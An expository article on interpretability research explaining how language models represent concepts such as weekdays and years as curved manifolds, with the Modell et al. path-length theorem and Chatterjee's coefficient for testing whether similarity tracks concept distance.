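# Testing whether similarity inside language models follows distances between concepts

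## Features, vectors and distances

A language model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them based on the surrounding text. Each vector contains a few thousand numbers, so it represents a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions. The vectors for related values of one concept often form recognisable shapes. For example, the vectors for the days of the week lie around a loop in calendar order, and those for the years of the twentieth century follow a curve.

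Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that examines the insides of trained networks to find out how they compute, want to know whether distances in such shapes mean anything. One precise version of this question is whether the distance between two concept values determines how similar their vectors are. For example, the gap in years between 1950 and 1980 would determine the similarity of the vectors for those two years. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) built a theory around this idea and proposed two tests of it.

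### Representations as sums of directions

A *representation* is the vector that a language model computes for an input. Researchers usually take it from one token at one layer, such as the word "Monday" at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a small open model. Text-embedding models, which companies sell for search and recommendation, return a single vector for a whole text. The OpenAI embedding model that Modell and colleagues studied returns a vector of 3,072 numbers, scaled to length one.

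The individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves. The usual way round this is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put into the form that much later work starts from. Each feature of the input (the text is a question, the text is about dogs) has a direction of its own, and the representation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this as

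f(ℓ) = z₁(ℓ)a₁ + z₂(ℓ)a₂ + … + zₘ(ℓ)aₘ

where ℓ is a text, zᵢ(ℓ) is the value of feature i for that text, and aᵢ is a fixed vector. Deciding whether a text is about dogs may take a very complicated computation. The hypothesis only requires the last step, from feature values to vector, to be linear. Garg and colleagues keep this apart from *linear accessibility*, the claim that one can get zᵢ back, within a small error, by taking the inner product of the representation with a fixed "probe" vector. They prove that accessibility is the more demanding property.

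A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but a model that writes fluent text presumably keeps track of far more than a few thousand features. The proposed explanation, *superposition*, is that the model represents features as almost perpendicular directions, and a high-dimensional space has room for enormous numbers of those. The features interfere because a probe for one also picks up a little of the others, but the errors stay small as long as few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored additional ones at other angles. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are active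 at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to read the features linearly at a fixed accuracy. For fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition makes it harder to compare a model's representations of "Monday" and "Tuesday". The representation of "Monday" in a sentence also contains the sentence's topic, its tone and much else, so two raw vectors may be similar for reasons unrelated to the calendar.

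*Sparse autoencoders* are the most common tool for pulling the parts apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a representation x from a short list of active directions. It multiplies x by a matrix E and sets all negative results to zero (the function ReLU), which gives a long code made up mostly of zeros. It then multiplies the code by a matrix D, whose columns are the "dictionary elements". Training minimises

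‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in the code)

so the first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second penalises the use of many elements. In practice a smoother penalty replaces the count, which has no useful gradient. To isolate one concept, a researcher keeps the dictionary elements that belong to it, sets the others to zero and takes the partial sum.

### Loops instead of single directions

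A single direction with a strength can represent a feature that is either true or false, such as "the text is in Arabic". Weekdays don't fit this scheme well. If each day has its own direction, almost perpendicular to the other six, Tuesday is no closer to Wednesday than to Saturday. If all seven lie in order along one direction, Sunday is as far as possible from Monday, even though the two days are adjacent.

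In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped the dictionary elements of sparse autoencoders by similarity of direction, rebuilt the representations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the axes of greatest variation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

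Engels and colleagues defined a multi-dimensional feature as *irreducible* if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. The definition is meant to distinguish a circular feature, which takes two coordinates to describe, from two ordinary features that happen to occur together. Latitude and longitude, their example of a reducible pair, split into independent parts. The coordinates of a circle are dependent however the axes are turned, because the horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one. Real data meet such definitions only to a degree, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups on how close they were to irreducible. The day, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

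They also tested whether the models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything else in the vector with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day.

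It is less clear whether anything lies between the days. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes from its interpretability team, Chris Olah suggested that if "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had found the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon with nothing along the sides, but when they put "very early" or "very late" before a day, its representation in Mistral 7B moved towards the previous or the next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this in Llama 3.1 8B with clock times. The representation shifted by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted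 by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the loop changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

Sparse autoencoders themselves introduce a second complication. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found that none represented a curve or loop with a compact set of dictionary elements. The autoencoders instead spread each shape over many overlapping elements, which the paper calls dilution. For calendar years, some elements responded to the last digit, and so fired once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Grouping elements by similarity of direction, the criterion used to find the original circles, also worked poorly, and grouping them by which ones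 fire together worked better. A shape recovered this way may therefore be missing pieces, and its distances will depend somewhat on which elements the researcher kept.

None of this sinks the linear representation hypothesis. In the same 2024 note Olah pointed out that the older wording had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale like vectors. The loops contradict only the claim about dimension. Modell and colleagues write what survives as

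Ψ(x) = sum over the features f present in x of ρ_f(x) v_f(x)

Here Ψ(x) is the representation of input x, ρ_f(x) is the strength of feature f, and v_f(x) is a unit vector in a small subspace that belongs to f. If v_f is constant, this reduces to the old hypothesis. For weekdays, ρ measures how strongly the text concerns a weekday, and v specifies which one. The vector v_f(x) is the *feature representation*, and the shape it traces as the feature's value varies is the *representation manifold*.

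### Cosine similarity and straight-line distance

Since a vector's length represents the strength and its direction represents the value, a comparison of values should ignore length. *Cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v, does this. It equals their inner product u·v divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors with opposite directions.

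Feature representations have length one, so their cosine similarity is simply u·v, and it has an exact relation to ordinary distance. Multiplying out the squared length of the difference gives

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v = 1 + 1 − 2 u·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

For unit vectors, cosine similarity and straight-line distance determine each other, because the cosine equals 1 minus half the squared distance. Two unit vectors at 60 degrees have cosine 0.5 and lie at distance 1, while perpendicular ones have cosine 0 and lie at distance √2, about 1.41. Because the distance is squared, doubling a small distance makes the cosine's drop below 1 four times as large. For example, the cosine is 0.995 at distance 0.1 and 0.98 at distance 0.2.

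Straight-line distance is also measured through the surrounding space rather than along the manifold, so two points at opposite ends of a horseshoe-shaped curve can be close in a straight line even though the route along the curve is long. The length of the shortest route that stays on the manifold is called the *path length* or geodesic distance.

### A concept as a metric space

So far the distances have been distances between vectors. The comparison also needs a distance between the concept values themselves, and mathematicians have a standard list of what a distance must satisfy. A *metric space* is a set with a function d that assigns a non-negative number to each pair of its points, such that

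- d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same point,
- d(x, y) = d(y, x),
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour through y is never shorter than going direct.

These conditions rule out some natural-looking candidates for a distance, such as one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For three directions in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, this gives 0.5 for each neighbouring pair but 1.5 for the outer pair, which is more than the total of 1.0 for going through the middle direction. The square root of 2 − 2 × cosine meets the conditions because it is the ordinary straight-line distance between vectors of length one.

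Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space. A feature that is only present or absent is a space with a single point. Years form a line with the distance |x − y|, so 1900 and 1999 are 99 apart. Days of the week form a circle, and the distance between two days is the shorter way round. If the days are numbered 0 to 6, this is the smaller of |x − y| and 7 − |x − y|, so Sunday is one step from Monday. Kinds of animal form a tree, where the distance can be the number of branches on the route between two kinds. If spaniel and poodle branch off from dog, Siamese from cat, and dog and cat from mammal, then spaniel is 2 from poodle and 4 from Siamese.

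Choosing a distance between concepts adds an assumption beyond the choice of set. For example, the set of years from 1900 to 1999 does not determine whether the step from 1905 to 1906 must equal the step from 1995 to 1996. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026), a later paper on finding manifolds, avoids this assumption by defining a concept as a topological space, which has a notion of nearness and connection but no distances.

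### Bent wires and stretched wires

Two notions of "same shape" correspond to these two definitions. A straight wire ten centimetres long, with a mark at every centimetre, illustrates both. Bending the wire into an S shortens the straight-line distance between the end marks, but neighbouring marks are still one centimetre apart along the wire. With respect to path length, bending is an *isometry*, a match that preserves all distances. If the wire is elastic, stretching it evenly to twenty centimetres doubles every path length, and the match is an isometry up to scale. Stretching only the right half widens the gaps there but not on the left. The marks keep their order and the wire stays in one piece, so the match is still a *homeomorphism*, a one-to-one match that is continuous in both directions. Soldering the ends together is not a homeomorphism, because two different marks then occupy the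 same point.

A homeomorphism turns an interval into a curve and a circle into a loop, however crumpled. Seeing the years in order along a curve shows only that the mapping is a homeomorphism. For a feature with only a few separate values, we learn even less, because every one-to-one match between the seven days and seven separate points is a homeomorphism, including one that scrambles the week. The calendar order around the weekday loop is therefore already a fact about distances. If Gupta and colleagues are right that nothing lies between the days, a path from Monday to Tuesday exists only because a researcher has drawn a curve through the seven points.

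Features inside language models do lie along bent curves. When Modell and colleagues plotted the weekday and month loops of Mistral 7B in three dimensions, the loops that had looked like flat circles in earlier plots wove up and down. They suggest that this bending occurs because the next layer reads a representation largely through linear functions. If the layer needs only the value z of a feature, a simple arc in two dimensions is enough. If it also needs z², z³ and so on, each further function requires another dimension, and the curve has to wind through all of them. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) proves a related general result, that the geometry of the embedding determines exactly which functions of a feature a linear readout can represent.

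A manifold may also bend to produce particular distances between features. This idea goes back to a toy experiment that Olah and Josh Batson described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). They spaced many features evenly around a circle, let each data point activate only the features within a chosen length scale of a random angle, and watched how a small network's arrangement of the features changed with that scale. They called the results extremely preliminary. In the 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah observed that neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel vectors, yet a network may have to separate them more sharply than a plain circle allows. He suspected that manifolds "may be embedded in more complex ways than their topology suggests" because the extra bends produce a particular distance metric, and warned that the small components that researchers tend to discard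 as noise might be essential to that metric. Modell and colleagues, who credit the remark to Olah and Batson together, drew their research question from it. They asked what can be inferred from the distance between two feature representations about the distance between the corresponding values of the concept.

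## The hypothesis that similarity reflects distance

Modell and colleagues assume that each value of a feature has one representation, which changes continuously with the value. They also assume that, for nearby values, the distance between the values determines the cosine similarity of their representations. They prove that, if both assumptions hold, the length of any path along the representation manifold is a fixed multiple of the length of the matching path through the concept.

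### A continuous match between values and vectors

Take a text x that mentions a year. Let z(x) be the year, which is a point in the feature's metric space Z, and let v(x) be the feature representation. The first hypothesis, *continuous correspondence*, is that some continuous, one-to-one function φ from Z into the unit sphere satisfies

v(x) = φ(z(x))

for every input x in which the feature is present. The representation manifold M is then the set of all the vectors φ(z).

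This condition requires two texts about 1950 to have exactly the same v, whatever else they discuss, because other features represent everything else in them. Real representations can satisfy it only approximately.

Modell and colleagues also assume that Z is *compact*, which for a set of numbers means that it is bounded and contains its end points. It follows that φ is a homeomorphism. φ is continuous by hypothesis, but a homeomorphism also needs a continuous inverse, so that nearby vectors always come from nearby values. If the inverse were not continuous, there would be a value z and a sequence of values z₁, z₂, z₃, … that stay at least some fixed distance from z while their vectors approach φ(z). Because Z is compact, some subsequence of these values converges to a point z* in Z, which cannot be z. Since φ is continuous, the vectors along that subsequence approach φ(z*). They also approach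 φ(z), so φ(z*) = φ(z), which contradicts the assumption that φ is one-to-one.

The argument above requires the space to be compact. For example, the map φ(z) = (cos z, sin z) wraps the numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 2π around a circle. It is continuous and one-to-one, but it sends values just below 2π close to φ(0) even though they are far from 0 on the number line, so its inverse is not continuous. The set is not compact because it lacks its end point. If we instead measure distance by the shorter way round the circle, values just below 2π are close to 0, the space is compact, and the inverse is continuous. Modell and colleagues use this circular distance for hues and for dates of the year.

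### Similarity as a function of squared distance

The second hypothesis brings in the size of the distances. For a feature with distance d, there are a function g and a positive number ε such that

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²) whenever d(z, z′) ≤ ε

where g has a continuous second derivative and g′(0) < 0. Nobody needs to know g in advance. What matters is that its only input is the distance. If the distance between years is the number of years, then 1905 and 1906 must be exactly as similar as 1995 and 1996. The hypothesis puts no condition on pairs further apart than ε, a limit that matters later for what one may conclude about a whole concept.

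A representation can satisfy the first hypothesis and fail the second. Let z run from 0 to 2 and let φ(z) = (cos 0.5z², sin 0.5z²), a point that moves along an arc and speeds up as z increases. The map is continuous and one-to-one. The values 0 and 1 have cosine similarity 0.878, while 1 and 2 have 0.071, although both pairs are 1 apart. Equally spaced pairs also differ in similarity at smaller gaps, so no function g of |z − z′| fits the similarities. The same vectors satisfy the second hypothesis exactly when the candidate metric is |z² − z′²|, so the hypothesis is a claim about a representation and a candidate metric together.

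For unit vectors, the squared straight-line distance equals 2 − 2·cosine, and the square in g(d²) comes from this identity. If the cosine is close to 1 − c·d² for small d, the straight-line distance is close to √(2c)·d, which is proportional to the distance between the values. If the cosine instead fell like 1 − d, the vectors for two values d apart would be √(2d) apart. The distances between successive vectors would then add up to 14.1 over 100 equal steps from 0 to 1, and to 141 over 10,000 steps. This total grows without limit as the steps get smaller, so the curve traced by the vectors would be infinitely long.

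For features where Z contains paths of finite length, the condition g′(0) < 0 follows from the other assumptions. A positive g′(0) is impossible because g(0) = 1 and no cosine exceeds 1. If g′(0) were zero, nearby points would map to vectors so close together that any path of finite length in Z would have an image of length zero. The whole path would then map to a single vector, which the first hypothesis forbids. For these features, the restrictive assumptions are that g is smooth and that it depends only on distance.

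### A single arc

The simplest map that satisfies both hypotheses moves along a circle at constant speed:

φ(z) = (cos ωz, sin ωz), with d(z, z′) = |z − z′|

The inner product of two such vectors is cos ωz cos ωz′ + sin ωz sin ωz′, which equals cos(ωd). Written as a function of the squared distance s = d², this is

g(s) = cos(ω√s) = 1 − ω²s/2 + ω⁴s²/24 − …

The function g is differentiable at zero despite the square root, because the cosine series contains only even powers. Its slope there is g′(0) = −ω²/2, so √(−2g′(0)) = ω.

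With ω = 0.5, two values that are 2 apart have vectors at an angle of 1 radian, so their cosine similarity is 0.540. The straight line between the vectors has length √(2 − 2 × 0.540) = 0.959, and the arc has length 1, which is exactly 0.5 times the distance of 2. Dividing the arc into equal pieces and adding up the straight lines across them approximates its length, giving 0.990 with two pieces, 0.997 with four and 0.9996 with ten.

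Over longer gaps, the cosine becomes a poor measure of distance. It is −0.801 for values 5 apart but 0.284 for values 10 apart, so the more distant pair looks more similar. The arc lengths for these pairs are 2.5 and 5, still half the distance between the values.

### The path-length theorem

Modell and colleagues prove that the same proportionality holds for any feature that satisfies the two hypotheses. They first need a definition of length that works in any metric space. A path η in Z is a continuous route, with a point η(t) for each time t. Choose some stops along the route and add up the distances between consecutive stops. By the triangle inequality, an extra stop can only leave the sum the same or raise it. The length L(η) is the smallest number that no such sum exceeds. The corresponding path on the manifold is γ(t) = φ(η(t)), and its length L(γ) uses straight-line distances between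 vectors. The theorem is that for every path η of finite length,

L(γ) = √(−2g′(0)) × L(η)

Write k for √(−2g′(0)) and L for L(η). The proof applies the short-range hypothesis to many small steps.

1. **Cut the path finely.** Length does not depend on how fast one travels, so let η run at constant speed, and cut it into n pieces of length L/n, with n large enough that L/n ≤ ε. The distance dᵢ between the ends of piece i is at most L/n, so the second hypothesis applies to every piece.

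2. **Use the cosine identity.** Let sᵢ be the straight-line distance between the two vectors at the ends of piece i. Then sᵢ² = 2 − 2g(dᵢ²), and since g(0) = 1, this equals 2(g(0) − g(dᵢ²)).

3. **Expand g at zero.** By Taylor's theorem, g(dᵢ²) = g(0) + g′(0)dᵢ² + ½g″(cᵢ)dᵢ⁴ for some cᵢ between 0 and dᵢ². Substituting this gives sᵢ² = k²dᵢ² − g″(cᵢ)dᵢ⁴.

4. **Take square roots.** Any two non-negative numbers a and b satisfy |a − b| ≤ √|a² − b²|. If C is the largest size that g″ reaches on the range in question, then |sᵢ − k·dᵢ| ≤ √C·dᵢ².

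5. **Add up the pieces.** The total of the sᵢ differs from k times the total of the dᵢ by at most √C times the sum of the dᵢ². Each dᵢ is at most L/n and together they come to at most L, so the difference is at most √C·L²/n.

6. **Take the limit.** As n grows, this difference shrinks to zero. It remains to check that the two totals approach the two lengths. For any tolerance, some set of stops brings the total on the manifold close enough to L(γ), and another does the same for L(η). Pooling both sets with the stops from step 1 cannot worsen either approximation, and the bound in step 5 still holds. Hence L(γ) = k·L(η).

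The result covers every path, so shortest paths in Z correspond to shortest paths on M. The shortest path in Z between two years is as long as the number of years separating them, so the path length along the manifold is k times that number. The match is therefore an isometry up to scale. *How high is 'high'?* (2025), a statistics paper on the geometry of high-dimensional data, defines isometry in the same way and adds that, as a result, straight-line distance is also roughly proportional to the distance between the values when they are nearby.

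The theorem recovers path length in Z, which may differ from the candidate metric. For example, we can measure the distance between two points on a circle along the arc or straight across. The two metrics are nearly equal for close points and give every path the same length, so the manifold's path lengths cannot distinguish them. The theorem gives no information about the distances between values of a discrete feature, such as the days of the week or a tree of animals, because every continuous path stays at a single value.

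The constant k converts units of the concept into units of the representation space, and it also limits how flat the manifold can be. Suppose, for example, that representations of consecutive years have a cosine similarity of about 0.995. Then g′(0) is about −0.005 and k is 0.1, so the curve from 1900 to 1999 has length 9.9. A circle of radius one has a circumference of 6.28, so the curve cannot fit on it without overlapping itself and has to bend into at least a third dimension.

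### Why the curves bend

Bending does not alter path lengths, so the theorem is compatible with a great variety of shapes. The explanation that Modell and colleagues give for the bends, that they let the next layer read more functions of the value, has an exact form. A linear readout takes the inner product of φ(z) with a fixed vector w. If

φ(z) = b₀(z)v₀ + b₁(z)v₁ + … + bₘ(z)vₘ

for perpendicular unit vectors v₀, …, vₘ, then every linear readout is a weighted sum of the functions b₀, …, bₘ. A function outside this family is out of reach, whatever w is.

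For a value z between 0 and 1, the simple arc that makes only z readable has b₁ proportional to z, with b₀ set so that the vector has length one. To make all polynomials in z up to degree p readable, the representation needs coordinates proportional to 1, z, z², …, zᵖ, plus another coordinate to keep the length at one. The curve then spans p + 2 dimensions. The idea that models arrange their representations to make many functions readable is a working hypothesis. Modell and colleagues do not derive it from how training works.

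The constant-speed arc shows how restrictive two dimensions are. Every linear readout of (cos ωz, sin ωz) is a single wave in z, so none can be high during the 1960s and close to zero in all other decades. A model that writes about music or politics could plausibly use such a function.

Modell later looked for the readable functions directly. An ordinary linear probe starts from a fixed target, such as the year. His "Manifold Probe" instead searches for a smooth function f(z) and a linear readout that match each other as closely as possible, then for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. He applied it to Llama 2-7b, an open model from Meta, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The most readable function was very close to the release year at every layer. At layer 16, he rotated the five most readable functions to make them easier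 to interpret, and they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the 32 functions he examined singled out individual states.

The rotated time functions had R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 on titles held back for testing (1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average), so the separation is real but imperfect. A probe also shows only that a linear function could read the decade, not that a later layer does so. Modell partly addressed this by adding vectors from a three-dimensional version of the curve to the model's representations. This shifted the release years the model gave, most strongly around layers 8 and 14, but had no effect from about layer 20 onwards. The model evidently uses the curve, but the experiment did not isolate what the bends contribute.

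Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found related reasons for curvature in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. Its average representations for each count from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. A linear readout recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, so the model does not need six dimensions just to make the count readable.

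Part of their explanation is that the model needs enough resolution to distinguish 41 characters from 42 despite noise. If the counts lay at equal intervals along a single direction, the vectors for high counts would have to be very long, and the model's normalisation steps, which rescale vectors, would undo much of the spacing. On a curve that winds through several dimensions, neighbouring counts can be far enough apart while all the vectors keep similar lengths. In the theorem's terms, good resolution means that g falls steeply at zero, which makes k large and the curve long.

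The extra dimensions also allow rotation. An attention head, which passes information between tokens, detects that a line is nearly full by comparing the current count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve against the other, so that a count lines up with a line width slightly larger than itself. The inner product is then large just before the line is full. In one dimension, a linear map can only stretch or flip, so the product of count and width would grow steadily and give no signal at the boundary.

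Packing a long curve into few dimensions also affects the similarities. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the cosine similarity between the vectors for two counts is high when the counts are close, negative when they are further apart, and positive again when they are further apart still. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this "ringing" in a simulation of points on a sphere that attract their near neighbours and repel all others. In three dimensions, the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the shapes Modell and colleagues had plotted for colours, years and dates. We would therefore expect g to fall at short range and later rise when the curve is packed into few dimensions, and the second hypothesis allows this.

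A different detail of the counting curve fits the hypothesis less well. The sparse features that respond to particular counts cover wider ranges as the count grows, which suggests the model separates 140 from 141 less sharply than 10 from 11. If so, the plain difference between two counts is the wrong candidate metric, for the same reason as in the example of the accelerating arc.

### Origins in graphs and similarity matrices

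The core of the theorem is older than its use on language models, and two of its three authors had worked on it before. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2021), in *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance*, started from a table of similarities between items, such as the correlations between time series or the links in a network. They supposed that each item i has an unseen position Zᵢ and that the table has entries

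Aᵢⱼ = f(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) + noise

for an unknown function f, and asked how to recover the positions. Under standard conditions one can write f(x, y) as an inner product φ(x)·φ(y), where φ may have infinitely many coordinates. Factorising the table, which means finding vectors whose inner products roughly reproduce it, then yields noisy versions of the vectors φ(Zᵢ).

They proved that these vectors lie near a homeomorphic copy of the space of positions, and gave a formula for path lengths on it. In general, the copy stretches different regions and directions by different amounts, but if f(x, y) = h(‖x − y‖²) with h′(0) < 0, the stretching is the same everywhere. The lengths of shortest paths on the manifold are then proportional to ordinary distances between the positions, provided the space of positions is convex. This is the second hypothesis of the 2025 paper, except that an entry of a similarity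 table replaces the cosine.

Whiteley and colleagues built a network of about 10,000 airports, linking two if at least one flight connected them in a given month. They represented the airports as ten-dimensional vectors, scaled to length one so that busy airports would not dominate. A map drawn directly from the vectors distorted the United States, while a map based on path lengths put New York and Los Angeles at opposite ends of the country. They also analysed correlations between daily temperatures in 2,211 cities. Position along the resulting curve rose steadily with latitude but had no such relation to longitude. Of the two proposed variables, latitude therefore fit the data better, and finding this did not require specifying f.

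A year later, Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, extended the homeomorphism result from positions in ordinary space to any compact metric space. They also showed that the condition on f matters only for nearby pairs and stated the factor √(−2g′(0)) explicitly. Their result about lengths still required positions with coordinates and a function f that is differentiable in those coordinates. The 2025 proof needs only the distances between points on a path, so it also covers concepts without natural coordinates, as long as their values form continuous paths.

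The earlier papers derived the manifold from a statistical model of how the data arose. No comparable derivation guarantees that a trained language model has a function g for years or colours, so researchers have to check whether it exists for each concept and each model.

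## Measuring how far similarity depends on distance

The most direct check is to plot cosine similarity against the squared candidate distance. The researcher takes one feature representation for each value of the concept and plots one point for each pair of representations, so 100 years give 4,950 points.

If the second hypothesis holds for all pairs, the dots lie on a single curve, the graph of g, which starts to fall as distance increases from zero. If it fails, pairs at the same distance can have very different similarities, as on the accelerating arc from the previous section, where their dots would lie one above the other. Real representations are noisy, so Modell and colleagues look for a decreasing trend near zero and use a single number, Chatterjee's ξ, to measure how closely all the dots follow a function. They found that text embeddings usually fit a simple distance only after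 projection onto a few directions of greatest variation, so for those vectors the projection comes first.

Plotting the cosine against d² makes the trend near zero easier to see. For small d the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the dots start out along a straight line with slope g′(0). If they were plotted against d, they would start out flat, and a real decline would be easy to overlook.

The plot and the coefficient ξ cover different ranges of distance. The hypothesis applies only to pairs closer than ε, while ξ uses every pair. Of the 4,950 pairs of years, only 945 are ten years apart or less, so the value of ξ depends mostly on pairs further apart than that.

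### Chatterjee's coefficient

Chatterjee (2019), in *A New Coefficient of Correlation*, looked for a coefficient as simple as the classical ones that approaches 1 only when one variable is a function of the other, whatever the function's shape. To compute it, sort the n pairs by distance and replace each similarity by its rank, from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest. Let r(i) be the rank of the i-th pair in the sorted list. Then

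ξ = 1 − 3 Σ|r(i+1) − r(i)| / (n² − 1)

where the sum runs over the n − 1 jumps between neighbours in the list. If similarity is nearly a smooth function of distance, neighbours have nearly equal similarities and the jumps are small. If distance is irrelevant, the ranks come in random order. Two different ranks picked at random differ by (n + 1)/3 on average, so the n − 1 jumps then add up to about (n² − 1)/3. The coefficient is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the actual total to the total expected from a random order.

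Suppose that six pairs, sorted by distance, have similarity ranks 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The five jumps between neighbouring ranks are all 1, so ξ = 1 − 15/35 = 0.571. This is the highest possible value for six pairs, because neighbouring ranks differ by at least 1. In general the maximum is (n − 2)/(n + 1), which is 0.857 for 20 pairs and 0.970 for 100, and approaches 1 as n grows. A value of 0.57 would therefore be mediocre for several thousand pairs.

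Now suppose the ranks are 6, 4, 2, 1, 3, 5, so that similarity falls with distance and then rises again. The jumps are 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 9, so ξ = 1 − 27/35 = 0.229. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how steadily one variable rises or falls with the other, is −0.257. With more pairs in the same pattern, the total jump is 2n − 3, which grows much more slowly than n². As a result, ξ is 0.722 for 20 pairs and 0.941 for 100, and it also approaches 1, which indicates an almost perfect relation. Spearman's correlation is −0.015 for 100 pairs and approaches 0, so it fails to detect the relation even with more data.

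An example in the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, illustrates intermediate values of ξ. For 100 points on a sine wave of amplitude 1, with x between 0 and 10, ξ is 0.90. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 lowers ξ to 0.80, 0.42 or 0.17, respectively.

### Pairs at the same distance

The formula requires sorting pairs by distance, but for many concepts some distances are tied, so the order isn't unique. The 4,950 pairs of years have only 99 different distances, and 99 of the pairs are exactly one year apart. The 21 pairs of weekdays have three distances, with seven pairs at each. Chatterjee recommends putting tied pairs in random order and, if the sample is small, averaging ξ over the possible orders.

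SciPy's function does not break ties at random, so the user has to do so by adding a little noise to the distances. In an extreme case, if all six pairs in the first example had the same distance and happened to be listed in the data file in order of similarity, a program that kept the file's order would return 0.571, even though distance explains nothing. The average over all possible orders is exactly 0. A similar problem could arise with years if a file lists the one-year gaps from 1900–1901 to 1998–1999 and similarity drifts slowly over the century. Neighbours in the list would then have similar ranks for reasons unrelated to distance.

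Ties among the similarities are rarer, because cosines have many decimal places. For these, Chatterjee gives a second version of the formula. Let r(i) be the number of similarities less than or equal to the i-th one, and l(i) the number greater than or equal to it. Then

ξ = 1 − n Σ|r(i+1) − r(i)| / (2 Σ l(i)(n − l(i)))

Without ties, the l(i) are the numbers 1 to n in some order. The denominator is then n(n² − 1)/3, and the formula reduces to the simpler one.

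### What the coefficient estimates

Write X for the distance of a randomly drawn pair, Y for its similarity and μ for the distribution of Y. Chatterjee proved that for independent draws, as n grows, the coefficient converges to

ξ(X, Y) = ∫ Var(E[1{Y ≥ t} | X]) dμ(t) / ∫ Var(1{Y ≥ t}) dμ(t)

The indicator 1{Y ≥ t} is 1 if the similarity is at least t and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the variance of this indicator, averaged over thresholds t that follow the distribution of the similarities. The numerator is the part of this average variance that distance accounts for. If distance determines the indicator at every threshold, the two are equal and ξ is 1. If knowing the distance never changes the probability that the similarity is at least t, the numerator is 0, and so is ξ. Chatterjee also proved the converses, so ξ(X, Y) is 1 only if Y is a noiseless function of X, and 0 only if X and Y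 are independent.

The link between this ratio and the jumps is less obvious. Chatterjee (2022), in *A survey of some recent developments in measures of association*, sketches the argument. Neighbours in the sorted list have almost the same distance, so their similarities behave like two independent draws at that distance. The jump between their ranks counts the thresholds that separate them, that is, the questions to which they give different answers. If the probability of a yes is p, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one answer. The average jump therefore measures the variance that remains once the distance is known. For continuous similarities, this gives

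ξ(X, Y) = 1 − 3 × E|F(Y) − F(Y′)|

where Y and Y′ are two independent draws at the same distance, and F(Y) is the proportion of all similarities that are no greater than Y.

The population quantity lies between 0 and 1, but the coefficient computed from data can fall to about −0.5 when high and low ranks alternate. Chatterjee interprets a large negative value only as a sign that the data do not resemble independent draws. Pairs of items are never fully independent, because pairs such as 1950–1960 and 1950–1970 share the vector for 1950. This makes it harder to calculate what chance alone would produce.

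### Direction, order and scale

The coefficient does not measure direction. Ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 also give 0.571, so ξ can be high even when similarity increases with distance. The researcher therefore has to check that g decreases at zero, either from the plot or by computing Spearman's correlation for nearby pairs only.

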